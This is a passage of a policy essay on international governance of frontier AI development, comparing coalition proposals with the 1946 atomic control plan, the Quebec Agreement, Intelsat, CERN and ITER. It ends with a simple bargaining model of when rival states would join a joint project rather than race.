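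Libnanews reports that the first phase will have more than €1 billion in resources. Private partners, including the American chip company AMD and the German group Schwarz Digits, would provide €800 million of this over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. The governments plan a consortium, open to other states, to pool public computing capacity. The consortium would be the shareholder of a non-profit laboratory that recruits researchers and chooses projects. The laboratory would study models of the physical world, new learning methods, simulation and tools for scientific research. The organisers expect to start operations in the second quarter of 2027.

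The seven governments are considering a contribution of 100 million hours of GPU time a year (GPUs are the processors that do most AI training), equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. On H100s working at 40 per cent of their peak speed, a year's allowance would give roughly 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the laboratory used all of it to train a single model, the run would be about a seventh of the size at which MacAskill's treaty requires permission. Newer chips would narrow the gap but not close it. Belfield expected a frontier training run in 2030 to need tens of millions of H100s or their equivalent.

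The initiative is not an authority either, because it does not restrict anyone else's training. At the same Paris summit, the French company Mistral and the Dutch firm ASML promised to develop computing capacity for leading European models. The initiative is also a small part of the €500 billion or more in investment that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen says Europe needs for "tech sovereignty", as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

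The founders' motives matter more here than their budget. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes the laboratory as part of an effort to rely less on American and Chinese providers. In HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii în fața SUA*, von der Leyen complains that both countries restricted access to leading technology over the previous year, and French President Emmanuel Macron speaks of a race that Europe can win. Germany and the Netherlands, two of the seven countries behind the laboratory, are also on MacAskill's list of founders. If even close allies of the United States respond to limited access by building their own laboratory, a country that is completely excluded will probably do more.

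### Would outsiders join or compete?

Supporters of a coalition expect it to grow, so they see a partial authority that other countries can join as the quickest way to a universal one. In the online discussion of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, one participant argues that membership of a multilateral project removes a country's incentive to develop frontier AI itself, and perhaps to release it openly. Each new member would also make staying out less attractive, since outsiders would have one fewer supplier of chips and one fewer market for their own AI. MacAskill adds that a small group can reach agreement faster than a large one.

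This might well work for most countries. Perhaps 180 of them have no realistic prospect of building frontier AI, so they would give up little in return for what the project offers them. Adding Peru or Norway would not remove a competitor, but it could help close off places where someone might build an unregulated data centre, which Belfield calls "compute havens".

China would have to give up much more for a similar payment. It has about 17 per cent of the world's population, so if every country were in good standing, its share of the reserved equity would be about 0.9 per cent of total equity. In return it would have to end its own frontier training, except for runs the project approved. It still could not buy H100s, and the members would vote on whether it remained in good standing. They could withdraw that standing after China had closed its own programmes. MacAskill's proposal includes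 a promise not to use AI against any country's sovereignty, but this might not satisfy a state that had just given up its best defence against AI.

Promising American leaders that the coalition would secure their dominance would help win their support, but Chinese leaders would hear the promise too and would likely be alarmed. They would then see a group that had excluded them from control begin training runs up to ten times larger than before, with the stated goal of building superintelligence. MacAskill lists racing or conflict among the disadvantages of leaving China out.

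Belfield argues that a rival that cannot win the race has only three options: accept American dominance, reach an agreement, or threaten to escalate. Escalation could mean espionage, cyberattacks, a blockade or even threats to strike data centres. He is inferring how any state in that position would reason, not describing Chinese policy, and his argument assumes that the rival has already lost. If Chinese developers are only about six months behind, as Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate how long the United States could pause alone, China could instead keep racing. It could put more money into its own chips and offer its models to countries that disliked the coalition's terms. There would then be two competing blocs, each with a reason to develop AI quickly.

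Chip controls are supposed to prevent that. Belfield recognises that they encourage smuggling, a domestic chip industry and training methods that need less compute. But in 2024 he judged that the smuggling was small and that China was years, if not decades, from self-sufficiency in chips. He may be right about the chips, but Chinese companies have kept releasing strong models under the existing controls, so a coalition could not count on its lead lasting long enough to make China give in.

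A coalition might still make an agreement with China easier than a purely American project would. Its partners would have to tell one another when a large training run would start, how long it would last and how much compute it would use. Belfield suggests passing some of this on to rivals, along with edited versions of risk assessments and test results, so that they have less reason to fear a secret breakthrough. The final phase of his proposed partnership is agreements with adversaries. Timing makes these difficult, because China has little reason to accept a junior place while the race is close, and the coalition's members have little reason to offer anything better once they are far ahead.

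The rules for outsiders could reduce this problem. Under Belfield's chips agreement, a country could gain access to chips by meeting published safeguards, which he notes would give China a way out of export controls that currently offer none. In MacAskill's coalition, members would instead vote on who was in good standing. The coalition could replace that vote with a test applied by inspectors, which members would find harder to abuse, and could also let compliant outsiders buy chips. Neither change would give China a say in how the coalition used superintelligence, which is probably what China would care about most. Making China a founding member might, but MacAskill leaves that out because he expects the United States to refuse.

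## Why did the 1946 plan for an international atomic authority fail?

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority take over the dangerous parts of the atomic industry everywhere, including in the United States. It and its main rival, the Soviet Union, never agreed on terms. MacAskill doubts that the United States would make China a similar offer today. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) treats the episode as a rare case in which influential people in the leading state seriously considered giving up its monopoly.

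Scientists had pressed for international control before anyone had tested a bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt of a post-war arms race. Churchill thought Bohr had come close to "mortal crimes" by discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. After Hiroshima, international control became a respectable idea. Stalin agreed in December 1945 to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the American government needed a plan to present to it.

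### The case against relying on inspectors

The State Department asked five consultants to draft a plan for the international control of atomic energy. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb, supplied most of the physics, and the other three were executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. The group wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). Historians usually call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State whose committee oversaw the work.

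The consultants first considered a scheme in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check, but they unanimously rejected it. A reactor that generates power can also make plutonium, so a peaceful programme and a weapons programme look the same through most of their stages, and inspectors would have to work out what the operators intended. They would need about 300 people to watch a single diffusion plant for enriching uranium. Few good scientists would want a career in inspection, and without them the inspectors would miss factories that used methods they had never heard of. A country that doubted its neighbours' promises would also have a reason to start a secret programme of its own.

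The 1946 plan proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN that would control the world's uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, the refineries, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could operate safer reactors under licence. Because nobody else could lawfully mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation and a "red light", whatever its owner said it was for. The compute limits in MAGIC and in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI.

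The consultants also thought that an agency with only police powers would soon know less than the people it watched. This is a better argument for an AI authority that builds AI systems itself than most of the arguments its supporters use. A licensing body that did no advanced research might not notice a new method that made small training runs dangerous. But the atomic authority could study explosives without creating something that might escape its control, and Scher and colleagues deny that an AI laboratory could do the same.

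The plan prepared for the authority's possible collapse by spreading its plants and stockpiles among countries. If one government seized those on its soil, the others would have similar facilities on theirs. Forethought's suggestion that founding members divide up a joint project's data centres serves much the same purpose. The consultants also considered breakout time, meaning how long a violator needs to succeed. They estimated that a country that diverted the fuel from one licensed power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons.

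That estimate depended on "denaturing", the addition of another isotope to make reactor fuel unsuitable for bombs. The consultants admitted that a country could remove the isotope with a large effort, and critics soon attacked the idea. The government published the report on 28 March 1946. According to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), by 9 April General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the bomb project, had gathered leading scientists to consider how much safety denaturing offered. Denaturing offered much less than the consultants had hoped, so the authority would have had to run more of the industry itself.

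### What Baruch changed

In March 1946 President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to represent the United States on the UN commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's plan. Under the version he presented that June, violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. He also returned mining and refining to private industry, under licence or inspection. This weakened the consultants' best idea, which was that any uranium mine outside the authority's hands would in itself be a warning.

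Baruch insisted on surveying Soviet resources first, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. The consultants had also put raw materials first, and Acheson's committee had pointed out that the United States need not stop making bombs when the authority opened. But the consultants had left most of the timetable to negotiation. Zaidi and Dafoe describe Baruch's sequence as a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn where the Soviet uranium was and then withdraw, having given up very little.

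Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, made the same criticism at the time. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, which were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The United States wanted information on both before deciding whether to continue negotiations.

The argument over the Security Council veto attracted more attention but probably mattered less. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all saw that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, even by declaring war, regardless of how the Council voted. By then Baruch had publicly insisted on ending the veto so often that he had little room to compromise.

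### The Soviet reply and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a rival plan on 19 June 1946 that put disarmament first. Countries would promise never to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Violations would be a crime against humanity, but each country would set the penalties in its own laws. One committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would see that countries kept the agreement. Both would answer to the Security Council, where the veto would remain.

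The Soviet counterproposal would have required the United States to give up all its atomic bombs in return for a promise it could not check. Historians believe that the Soviet government did not expect the Americans to accept, and that it wanted propaganda and perhaps information about the American programme.

In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. An atomic authority would have been of little use without the Soviet Union, so the abstentions amounted to a veto. Talks continued without progress, and by the middle of 1947 even Oppenheimer was asking Baruch's successor to withdraw from them. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the United States no longer had a monopoly to give up. The number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

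### Could a better offer have worked?

The order of concessions was the most visible cause of the failure. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the Americans could go on making bombs during most of the process. The United States could have answered that complaint and made the plan fairer by halting bomb production when the survey of Soviet uranium began.

The plan would not have solved the problem of secrecy. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it which Soviet sites to bomb, at a time when several American generals favoured using force before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Stalin opposed foreign inspectors in any case. The Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised Gromyko's delegation, expected that any international controlling body would probably be American in reality. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a monitoring scheme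 that gave the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

The Soviet bomb programme was also well under way. Stalin had been fully committed to it since August 1945, and one historian estimates that it cost more than the American one. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Gromyko was not a neutral witness and was speaking long after the events, but his claim fits what Stalin was spending. He added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his weapons either, so each leader's refusal gave the other a reason to refuse.

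He was probably right about Truman. The United States had far fewer troops in Europe than the Soviet Union, so its planners relied on the bomb to deter an invasion, and many officials expected the country to be the only one with the bomb for years. Groves usually said twenty years, partly because of a secret effort with Britain to buy up the world's uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that this effort covered 97 per cent of output. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but secrecy rules kept their view out of the debate. The Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima. A government that expects a twenty-year lead will demand large concessions for giving it up, and better information might have made the American offer more generous.

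Mutual distrust between the United States and the Soviet Union made agreement harder. The two countries quarrelled over Poland, Germany and Iran, and in February 1946 the press reported a Soviet spy ring in North America. Oppenheimer thought Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of the explanation, but not all of it. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), Oppenheimer also blamed the Americans for working through UN meetings instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly, and for calling for openness while guarding their own secrets.

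Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They doubt that clearer thinking in Washington would have saved the plan. Agreement might have been possible if Stalin had died in 1945, if the two sides had been equally strong, or if their leaders had feared an arms race far more than they did. This seems right, though historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, and we can't tell from a single case how likely failure was. But the evidence against blaming Baruch alone is strong. His changes made the offer worse, but Stalin would very likely have refused the original too.

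### Broad support, weakly held

The plan's failure is perhaps less surprising than how far it got. Within a year of Hiroshima, a proposal to put the atomic industry under an international body had become official American policy. The war had made people receptive to radical ideas, and the scientists behind the plan were famous.

Much of the support was weak, however, and some was cynical. Secretary of State James Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to stop Congress from taking over atomic diplomacy. Other officials hoped to please the public by negotiating and to blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed. By mid-1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration was negotiating only for propaganda. In surveys from September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, even though 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long.

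Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that advocates of international control need the support of people who think mainly in terms of national power, because such people often hold the important offices, but that this support can disappear quickly. They also suggest approaching officials who are about to leave office. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had wanted concessions from the Soviet Union before sharing anything, but dropped that demand and called for an agreement just before he retired. Endorsements of an AI authority from presidents and ministers are therefore poor evidence of what they will give up. An early concession of something they value would be much better evidence.

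### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Any agreement between the United States and China would face the same problem of sequence. The two countries would have to decide who stops training first and who opens its data centres first. Each might also fear that inspectors would learn military secrets. Modern inspection methods may reduce that fear, but the countries would still have to agree on the order of these steps.

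Inspectors can weigh uranium, and a bomb needs a certain amount of it. With AI, they can count chips but cannot measure the training methods that determine how many chips a developer needs. However, Summerscales notes that by the 1950s uranium had turned out to be more abundant than people had believed, which made control of all the mines unworkable. The consultants had hoped only for a system that would stay valid for a decade or two.

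In 1946 one state had the bomb and owned the industry that made it, whereas today several companies and two states are near the AI frontier. A bargain might be easier now, because rivals of similar strength could make matching concessions at each stage. But it would also involve companies that governments do not own, whose staff, investors and customers may resist.

AI's civilian value makes that resistance more likely. Atomic electricity was still a forecast in 1946, so the consultants could reserve about half of it for the authority without taking away anyone's existing business. AI is already a major industry, so an AI authority would have profits to share, but it would first have to forbid or take over work that people are paid to do.

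The danger from AI is also harder to see than the danger from atomic bombs, which had already destroyed two cities by 1946. The case that people could lose control of an AI system relies more on theory. A permanent limit on AI might also be harder for a government to accept. Once a country can retaliate after any nuclear attack, extra warheads add little to its security, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having.

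In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich warns against treating this history as a blueprint. She argues that states had to negotiate the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology, and that most later crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where it lay. She is responding to the common claim that this line is clear for nuclear technology but not for AI. Denaturing was an early attempt to draw the nuclear line. An AI authority that monopolised only the dangerous capabilities, as Forethought wants, would probably face similar disputes.

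Röhrlich also points out that states adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not the most foolproof ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which opened in 1957, inspects nuclear facilities but does not own the world's mines and reactors, so it is closer to the system the 1946 consultants rejected than to the one they proposed. By the time governments accepted even this weaker system, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had the bomb.

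## What became of joint projects that were actually founded?

Two cases can show how partners treat each other after a joint project succeeds: the wartime merger of the British and American atomic bomb programmes, and Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill models his coalition. The 1946 plan can't, because it failed before anyone could build anything under it. The two cases are a small and favourable sample. The United States led both without the Soviet Union as a member, and both produced the technology their founders wanted. A fuller list would include failures such as the European Launcher Development Organisation of the 1960s, whose rocket never put a satellite into orbit.

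### The Quebec Agreement

Britain was ahead at first. In July 1941 a committee of British scientists concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible, perhaps within two years. Roosevelt suggested a joint effort that October, but Churchill took until December to reply, and the two programmes stayed separate. By July 1942 the Americans were overtaking. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was a "dwindling asset" and that the country would soon have little to bring to a merger. Bush and Conant had already decided that they could do without British help, and by early 1943 the Americans had stopped sharing information.

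British officials then estimated that building their own bomb would take 20,000 workers and 500,000 tons of steel, and that it would probably come too late for the war in Europe. They decided to approach the Americans again. By then Bush and Conant wanted a few British scientists, above all the physicist James Chadwick, and Roosevelt and Churchill signed an agreement at Quebec on 19 August 1943.

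The *Quebec Agreement* (1943), available from Atomic Archive, barred Britain and the United States from using the bomb against each other. Each needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or to pass information to third parties. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would agree on the programme of work, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes over the agreement's meaning. On paper, Britain could veto an American atomic attack, which is more power than any single ally would have in MacAskill's coalition.

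Other clauses were much weaker. The partners promised a full exchange of information in scientific research, but left the exchange on large plants, where the United States was spending most of the money, to ad hoc arrangements. General Groves used the vague wording to keep the British out of much of the work. Scientists at a British and Canadian laboratory in Montreal, for example, could see data from American research reactors but nothing about the production reactors at Hanford or the chemistry of plutonium. The committee met only eight times in two years. Britain also let the American president set the terms on which it would share in any post-war commercial benefits. The agreement did not specify how long it would last or whether the exchange of information would continue after the war.

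Negotiators went from an outline to a signed agreement in only four weeks, partly by leaving out the questions Britain would later need answered.

### How Britain lost its place

Britain kept its side of the agreement. Chadwick gave up hope of a separate wartime project and helped Groves get the people he asked for. Four members of the British mission became group leaders at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. The Americans respected the consent clause too, and Britain formally agreed in July 1945 to the use of the bomb against Japan.

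In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in a second secret document that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after the war until both countries chose to end it. Roosevelt told almost none of his advisers and died seven months later. When the British brought up the document in June 1945, American officials could not find their copy. Someone had apparently filed it among a naval aide's papers, perhaps because they thought the project's British code name, "Tube Alloys", had to do with ships.

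In November 1945 President Truman and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, promised "full and effective cooperation", but replaced the need for consent with "prior consultation". By April 1946 Truman was telling Attlee that the promise did not oblige the United States to help Britain build an atomic plant. Congress, which knew about neither wartime agreement, then passed the McMahon Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. From January 1947 the act barred sharing secret atomic information with any other country, including Britain. British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written days before.

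Britain had few defenders because the Quebec Agreement had been kept secret. A Soviet spy reported its terms to Moscow sixteen days after the signing, but the congressional committee on atomic energy did not learn of them until May 1947. Its members were furious that another country had a veto over American weapons. In January 1948 the United States, Britain and Canada replaced the agreement with a much more limited exchange of information.

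Technical cooperation collapsed partly through bad luck, since Roosevelt died and the document went missing. Espionage also contributed, because the Soviet spy ring exposed in early 1946 included Alan Nunn May, a British physicist at the Montreal laboratory. A public treaty might have protected Britain better, although Congress can override a treaty with a later law. But the main reason for the collapse was probably that Britain had little left to withhold, since its scientists had already told the Americans what they knew. The Americans still needed new supplies of uranium, however, and Britain had a claim on the ore from the Congo. Groves and Chadwick agreed to split the ore equally in 1946, even as technical cooperation was collapsing.

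Allies in an AI project would face the same problem if they mainly contributed researchers, money or ideas, but less so if they supplied chipmaking equipment.

### Britain's way back

A British cabinet committee decided in January 1947 to build an independent bomb, a week after the McMahon Act took effect. The wartime project had given Britain many of the experts it needed, though with gaps in their knowledge, such as how to work plutonium metal. Britain tested a bomb off Western Australia on 3 October 1952. Bostrom worries that a country might use what it learns from a joint project in a programme at home. Britain did this, but only after the United States had shut it out.

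British leaders hoped the test would persuade the United States to share again, but a month later the Americans tested a far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Britain first successfully tested its own hydrogen bomb in November 1957. In 1958 Congress amended the McMahon Act, and on 3 July the two countries signed a Mutual Defence Agreement, which lets them exchange nuclear materials, technology and information. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 also contributed by making Americans keener to pool scientific work with allies, but the United States resumed full cooperation only after Britain had shown that it could build the weapons alone. An ally shut out of an AI project could likewise decide to build its own AI and compete with the project.

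### Why Intelsat formed quickly

Intelsat gave its junior members more durable rights. Rein and Frank, in *The Legal Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System*, trace Intelsat to 1961, when President John F. Kennedy offered American leadership in providing satellite communications worldwide. Congress then authorised a private company, Comsat, to set up the system with other countries. According to COMSAT (1978), Comsat was formed on 1 February 1963.

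The United States could have built the system without partners. European governments considered threatening to create a rival but realised they lacked the technology. But the American government wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and imposing a system from Washington would have been a poor way to do that. It also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a network that mostly served rich countries, and it needed other countries' consent for the ground stations on their territory.

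The negotiations to create Intelsat took less than two years. The American government kept the UN and developing countries out of the talks, partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would stall them. It negotiated mainly with a European bloc, Canada, Japan and Australia. The negotiators also postponed the permanent terms and signed only an interim agreement, whose text appears in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). The agreement needed only two signatures to take effect, so it entered into force on 20 August 1964, the day it opened for signature. Intelsat launched its first satellite the following April. It planned to cover most of the globe by late 1967 but did not do so until 1969.

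An AI coalition might copy the small group and the interim terms, but it could not count on the United States having the same motives. The American armed forces had their own satellites, so the country gave up very little military power by sharing civilian ones.

### A majority that still needed partners

Under the interim agreement, each member's votes matched its share of the costs, and Comsat cast the American votes. The American share was 60.1 per cent at first, according to *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, and could never fall below 50.5 per cent. New members could receive at most 17 per cent in total, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. These figures don't quite fit together, because a 17 per cent reduction would bring the American share down to 49.9 per cent, below the minimum. A starting share of about 61 per cent would fit better.

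Comsat held 61 per cent of the votes and could carry ordinary decisions alone. For fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts and Comsat's own fee as manager, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 percentage points, which meant a total of 73.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent together, so Comsat also needed some European support. If the members could not agree within sixty days, the margin for certain decisions about the first satellites fell to 8.5 points. Europe could therefore delay these decisions but could not block them if the other three countries sided with the United States.

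Requiring a margin of votes beyond the largest member's share protects small members better than a fixed two-thirds threshold. Under a two-thirds threshold, the United States would have been less than six percentage points short of passing decisions alone when Intelsat began, and a member with 70 per cent of the votes would need no other support. MacAskill's coalition, which is named after Intelsat, could open with the United States holding about 78 per cent of the votes, so he might do well to adopt Intelsat's margin too. It is hard to know how much the margin mattered in practice, because Intelsat's members took most decisions unanimously.

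### The renegotiation

The Europeans accepted American control partly because the interim agreement promised new terms. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, which would give Europe a stronger bargaining position later. Members had to receive a report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States then had to call a conference within three months, which it did. The negotiators were supposed to aim for new terms by 1 January 1970, but these took effect only on 12 February 1973.

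The delay suited the United States, which had wanted to keep the interim terms for as long as possible. Those terms stayed in force until the members replaced them, so no member lost votes when the target date passed. A firmer agreement could make the leader's extra votes expire on a fixed date, but the project would then need a fallback rule for making decisions.

| | Interim terms, from 1964 | Definitive terms, from 1973 |
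|---|---|---|
| US share of votes | About 61%, with a floor of 50.5% | In line with use of the system, up to 40% |
| Manager | Comsat | Intelsat itself, after a transition that ended in 1979 |
| Body with one vote per country | None | Assembly of Parties |
| Separate international systems | Not allowed | Possible after consultation |

The United States could have blocked Intelsat's new terms. According to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), they needed approval from two thirds of the members, together holding two thirds of the old voting shares. But the United States gave up its majority. By then it had won the argument it cared about most, over the design of the satellites. Intelsat used geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations, so poorer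 countries could join.

This is encouraging evidence that a leading state will keep a promise to share power, but only when its lead is shrinking and the remaining decisions matter less to it. Forethought's draft treaty for an AGI project would require definitive terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Five years after AGI, the United States might depend on its partners even less than it did on Britain in 1946, so the partners would be safer if they renegotiated before the project succeeded.

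### How Intelsat lost its monopoly

Intelsat's 1964 agreement called for a "single global" commercial system, and American policy helped make it one. A 1965 presidential directive banned non-Intelsat communications satellites from being launched in the United States, and until 1979 western Europe had no rocket of its own that could put such satellites into geostationary orbit. The Soviet Union set up a rival, Intersputnik, with eight allies in 1971, but it stayed small. Soviet satellite technology lagged behind, and most of the country's long-distance communications were domestic, so it had little reason to build a large international network. China has far stronger reasons to compete in AI than the Soviet Union had to compete in international satellite communications.

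The 1973 terms allowed separate systems, but a member planning one for international public traffic had to consult Intelsat first. The other members then considered whether it was technically compatible with the shared system and whether it would do that system significant economic harm, but they could only make a recommendation. The shortage of launchers had probably protected Intelsat better than this rule did. In 1974 the United States launched Symphonie, a French and German satellite, on condition that its owners not use it commercially. That condition helped convince European governments that they needed their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. Eutelsat, a European organisation, launched its first satellite in 1983. Controlling an input that others need can protect a monopoly for a time, but each refusal to supply it gives customers a reason to develop a substitute.

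The United States then allowed competition with Intelsat, the monopoly it had created. American companies applied to compete in 1983, and President Reagan approved separate systems the next year. Intelsat still had some protection under the rules, which appear in an American policy document reproduced by JAXA, Japan's space agency. Competitors could sell or lease capacity only for traffic that did not connect to the public telephone network. Officials accepted that no such rules could be "air-tight".

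Fibre-optic cables, which first crossed the Atlantic in 1988, took much of the telephone traffic. Intelsat also had to charge every customer the same rate for the same kind of service, so when competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it had to cut them in poor countries too, where it could otherwise have charged much more. With the Cold War over, the American government had less interest in paying for goodwill, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

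By then it had gradually lost a near-monopoly that it had held for more than a decade. Customers gained from the competition. Losing a monopoly would be more serious for an AI authority whose purpose was to keep dangerous systems out of other hands.

Some public obligations outlived the monopoly, with mixed success. An intergovernmental body called ITSO still watches over orbital positions and radio frequencies that the private company uses but the member states regard as their common heritage. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (June 2026) listed several positions lost in recent years. The latest loss followed a cancellation request. That request was made four days before the effective date of a treaty amendment meant to strengthen the members' protection.

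### CERN and ITER

Scientific collaborations have often lasted longer. Twelve European countries signed the CERN convention in 1953, and the laboratory is still growing. The convention rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results. No member can therefore gain a decisive weapon by taking over the laboratory, and none has much reason to cut the others off after a discovery. ITER, the fusion project, includes the United States, China and Russia. It is many years late, but Russia has continued to supply parts since invading Ukraine in 2022. Governments would find this cooperation much harder to accept if the reactor could help one of them win a war.

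Politics affects even these projects. In 2024, CERN ended most of its cooperation with Russia, which was never a member. These projects are easier to sustain than an AI authority would be, because members don't have to stop any work of their own.

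## When would rival states prefer a joint project to a race?

A state that joins an agreed monopoly gives up a race it might have won. It has little reason to join unless it expects to do at least as well under the agreement as in the race, allowing for the risk that either ends in disaster. A short calculation shows when two rivals can both gain from an agreement, and which disagreements would prevent one.

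### The joining condition

Suppose two states are competing to build superintelligence. Count the whole prize, meaning all the wealth and power that safe superintelligence would bring, as 1. The loser of the race gets nothing, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. A state then does at least as well by joining if

*s*(1 − *q*) ≥ *p*(1 − *r*)

where *s* is its share of the joint project, *p* is its chance of winning the race, *q* is the chance of disaster under the agreement and *r* is the chance of disaster under racing. The smallest share it will accept is therefore *p*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *q*). A deal is possible if the two states' smallest shares add up to no more than 100 per cent.

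The figures below are illustrations, not estimates. In all of them the chance of disaster under the agreement is 10 per cent.

| Each side's estimate of its own chance of winning | Chance of disaster in a race | Leader needs | Follower needs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 30% | 54% | 23% | 78% |
| 70% and 30% | 10% | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| 70% and 50% | 30% | 54% | 39% | 93% |
| 70% and 50% | 15% | 66% | 47% | 113% |

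In the first case, the two states have 22 per cent of the prize left to bargain over, all of which comes from avoiding the extra danger of a race. In the second, racing is no more dangerous than agreement, so neither state can gain from a deal without the other losing. When the two sides' chances of winning add up to 100 per cent, both can gain from a deal whenever racing is more dangerous than agreement, even if they dislike each other.

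The last two rows show what happens when both sides are optimistic. Their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 120 per cent, so at least one must be wrong. They can still reach a deal if both think a race is very dangerous, but not if they put the chance of disaster in a race below 25 per cent. Better evidence about who is ahead or about the danger could therefore make an agreement possible.

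This all assumes that a joint project would be safer than a race, but it might not be. Partners who pool computing power and methods may develop AI faster, and *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) concludes that cooperation then increases the expected damage unless the partners have to pay for the extra risk. Forethought worries that an international project would be more bureaucratic than an American one, and that incompetence could lead to an AI takeover. It also expects secrets to be harder to protect with more countries involved. If these problems raised *q* to the level of *r*, the states would have no reason to merge.

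### Changing the assumptions

In the formula, half the prize is worth half as much as all of it, but most governments would probably prefer a certain half to an even chance of everything or nothing. If each state instead values a share at its square root, a quarter of the prize is worth half as much as the whole. The leader in the first case above would then accept 30 per cent and the follower 5 per cent. Even the two optimists in the last row would need only 66 per cent between them.

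A government that mainly wants dominance would be less willing to join a joint project, because sharing control defeats its purpose. If both states valued a share at its square, so that half the prize was worth only a quarter as much as all of it, their demands in the first case would total 122 per cent, so no split could satisfy both. Persuading such governments would take much stronger arguments about the danger of racing.

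A disaster might also be much worse than losing. If it is as bad as winning is good, the leader's demand in the first case falls from 54 to 32 per cent and the follower's from 23 to about 1 per cent. Losses from racing itself also make a deal easier to reach. An extra loss equal to 6 per cent of the prize for each side would be just enough for the two optimists to reach a deal. Inspections and the loss of military secrets make a deal harder to reach because they come with the agreement.

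Second place may also be worth something. If the winner got 80 per cent of the prize and the loser 20, the leader would need 48 per cent and the follower 30. The total stays at 78 per cent, but the follower can hold out for more. An essay by the political scientist James Fearon in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, gives a reason to expect the loser to keep something. He argues that AGI would not provide a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons or a perfect defence against them, so even a far stronger state could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expects to lose its deterrent will still bargain, or attack, as if losing the race meant losing everything.

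Finally, states rely on companies to build frontier AI, and those companies have their own interests. If a joint project absorbed a company and gave its shareholders nothing, the company's *s* would be zero. It would prefer almost any race to the deal, and could lobby against an agreement that would benefit its country. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that OpenAI has already used competition with China as an argument against some regulation, including rules on copyrighted material. MacAskill's plan partly addresses this problem by hiring existing companies and letting large ones buy equity. Political leaders also have their own interests. A president who faces an election within four years may discount a danger that would arrive after it, or a benefit that a successor would enjoy.

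### Fearon's commitment problem

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why states fight. War destroys things, so some settlement should always leave both sides better off than fighting. He gives two main reasons why they may still fail to settle. Each state knows its own strength better than its rivals do, and has a reason to exaggerate it. States may also be unable to commit to a bargain, because no higher authority can enforce it.

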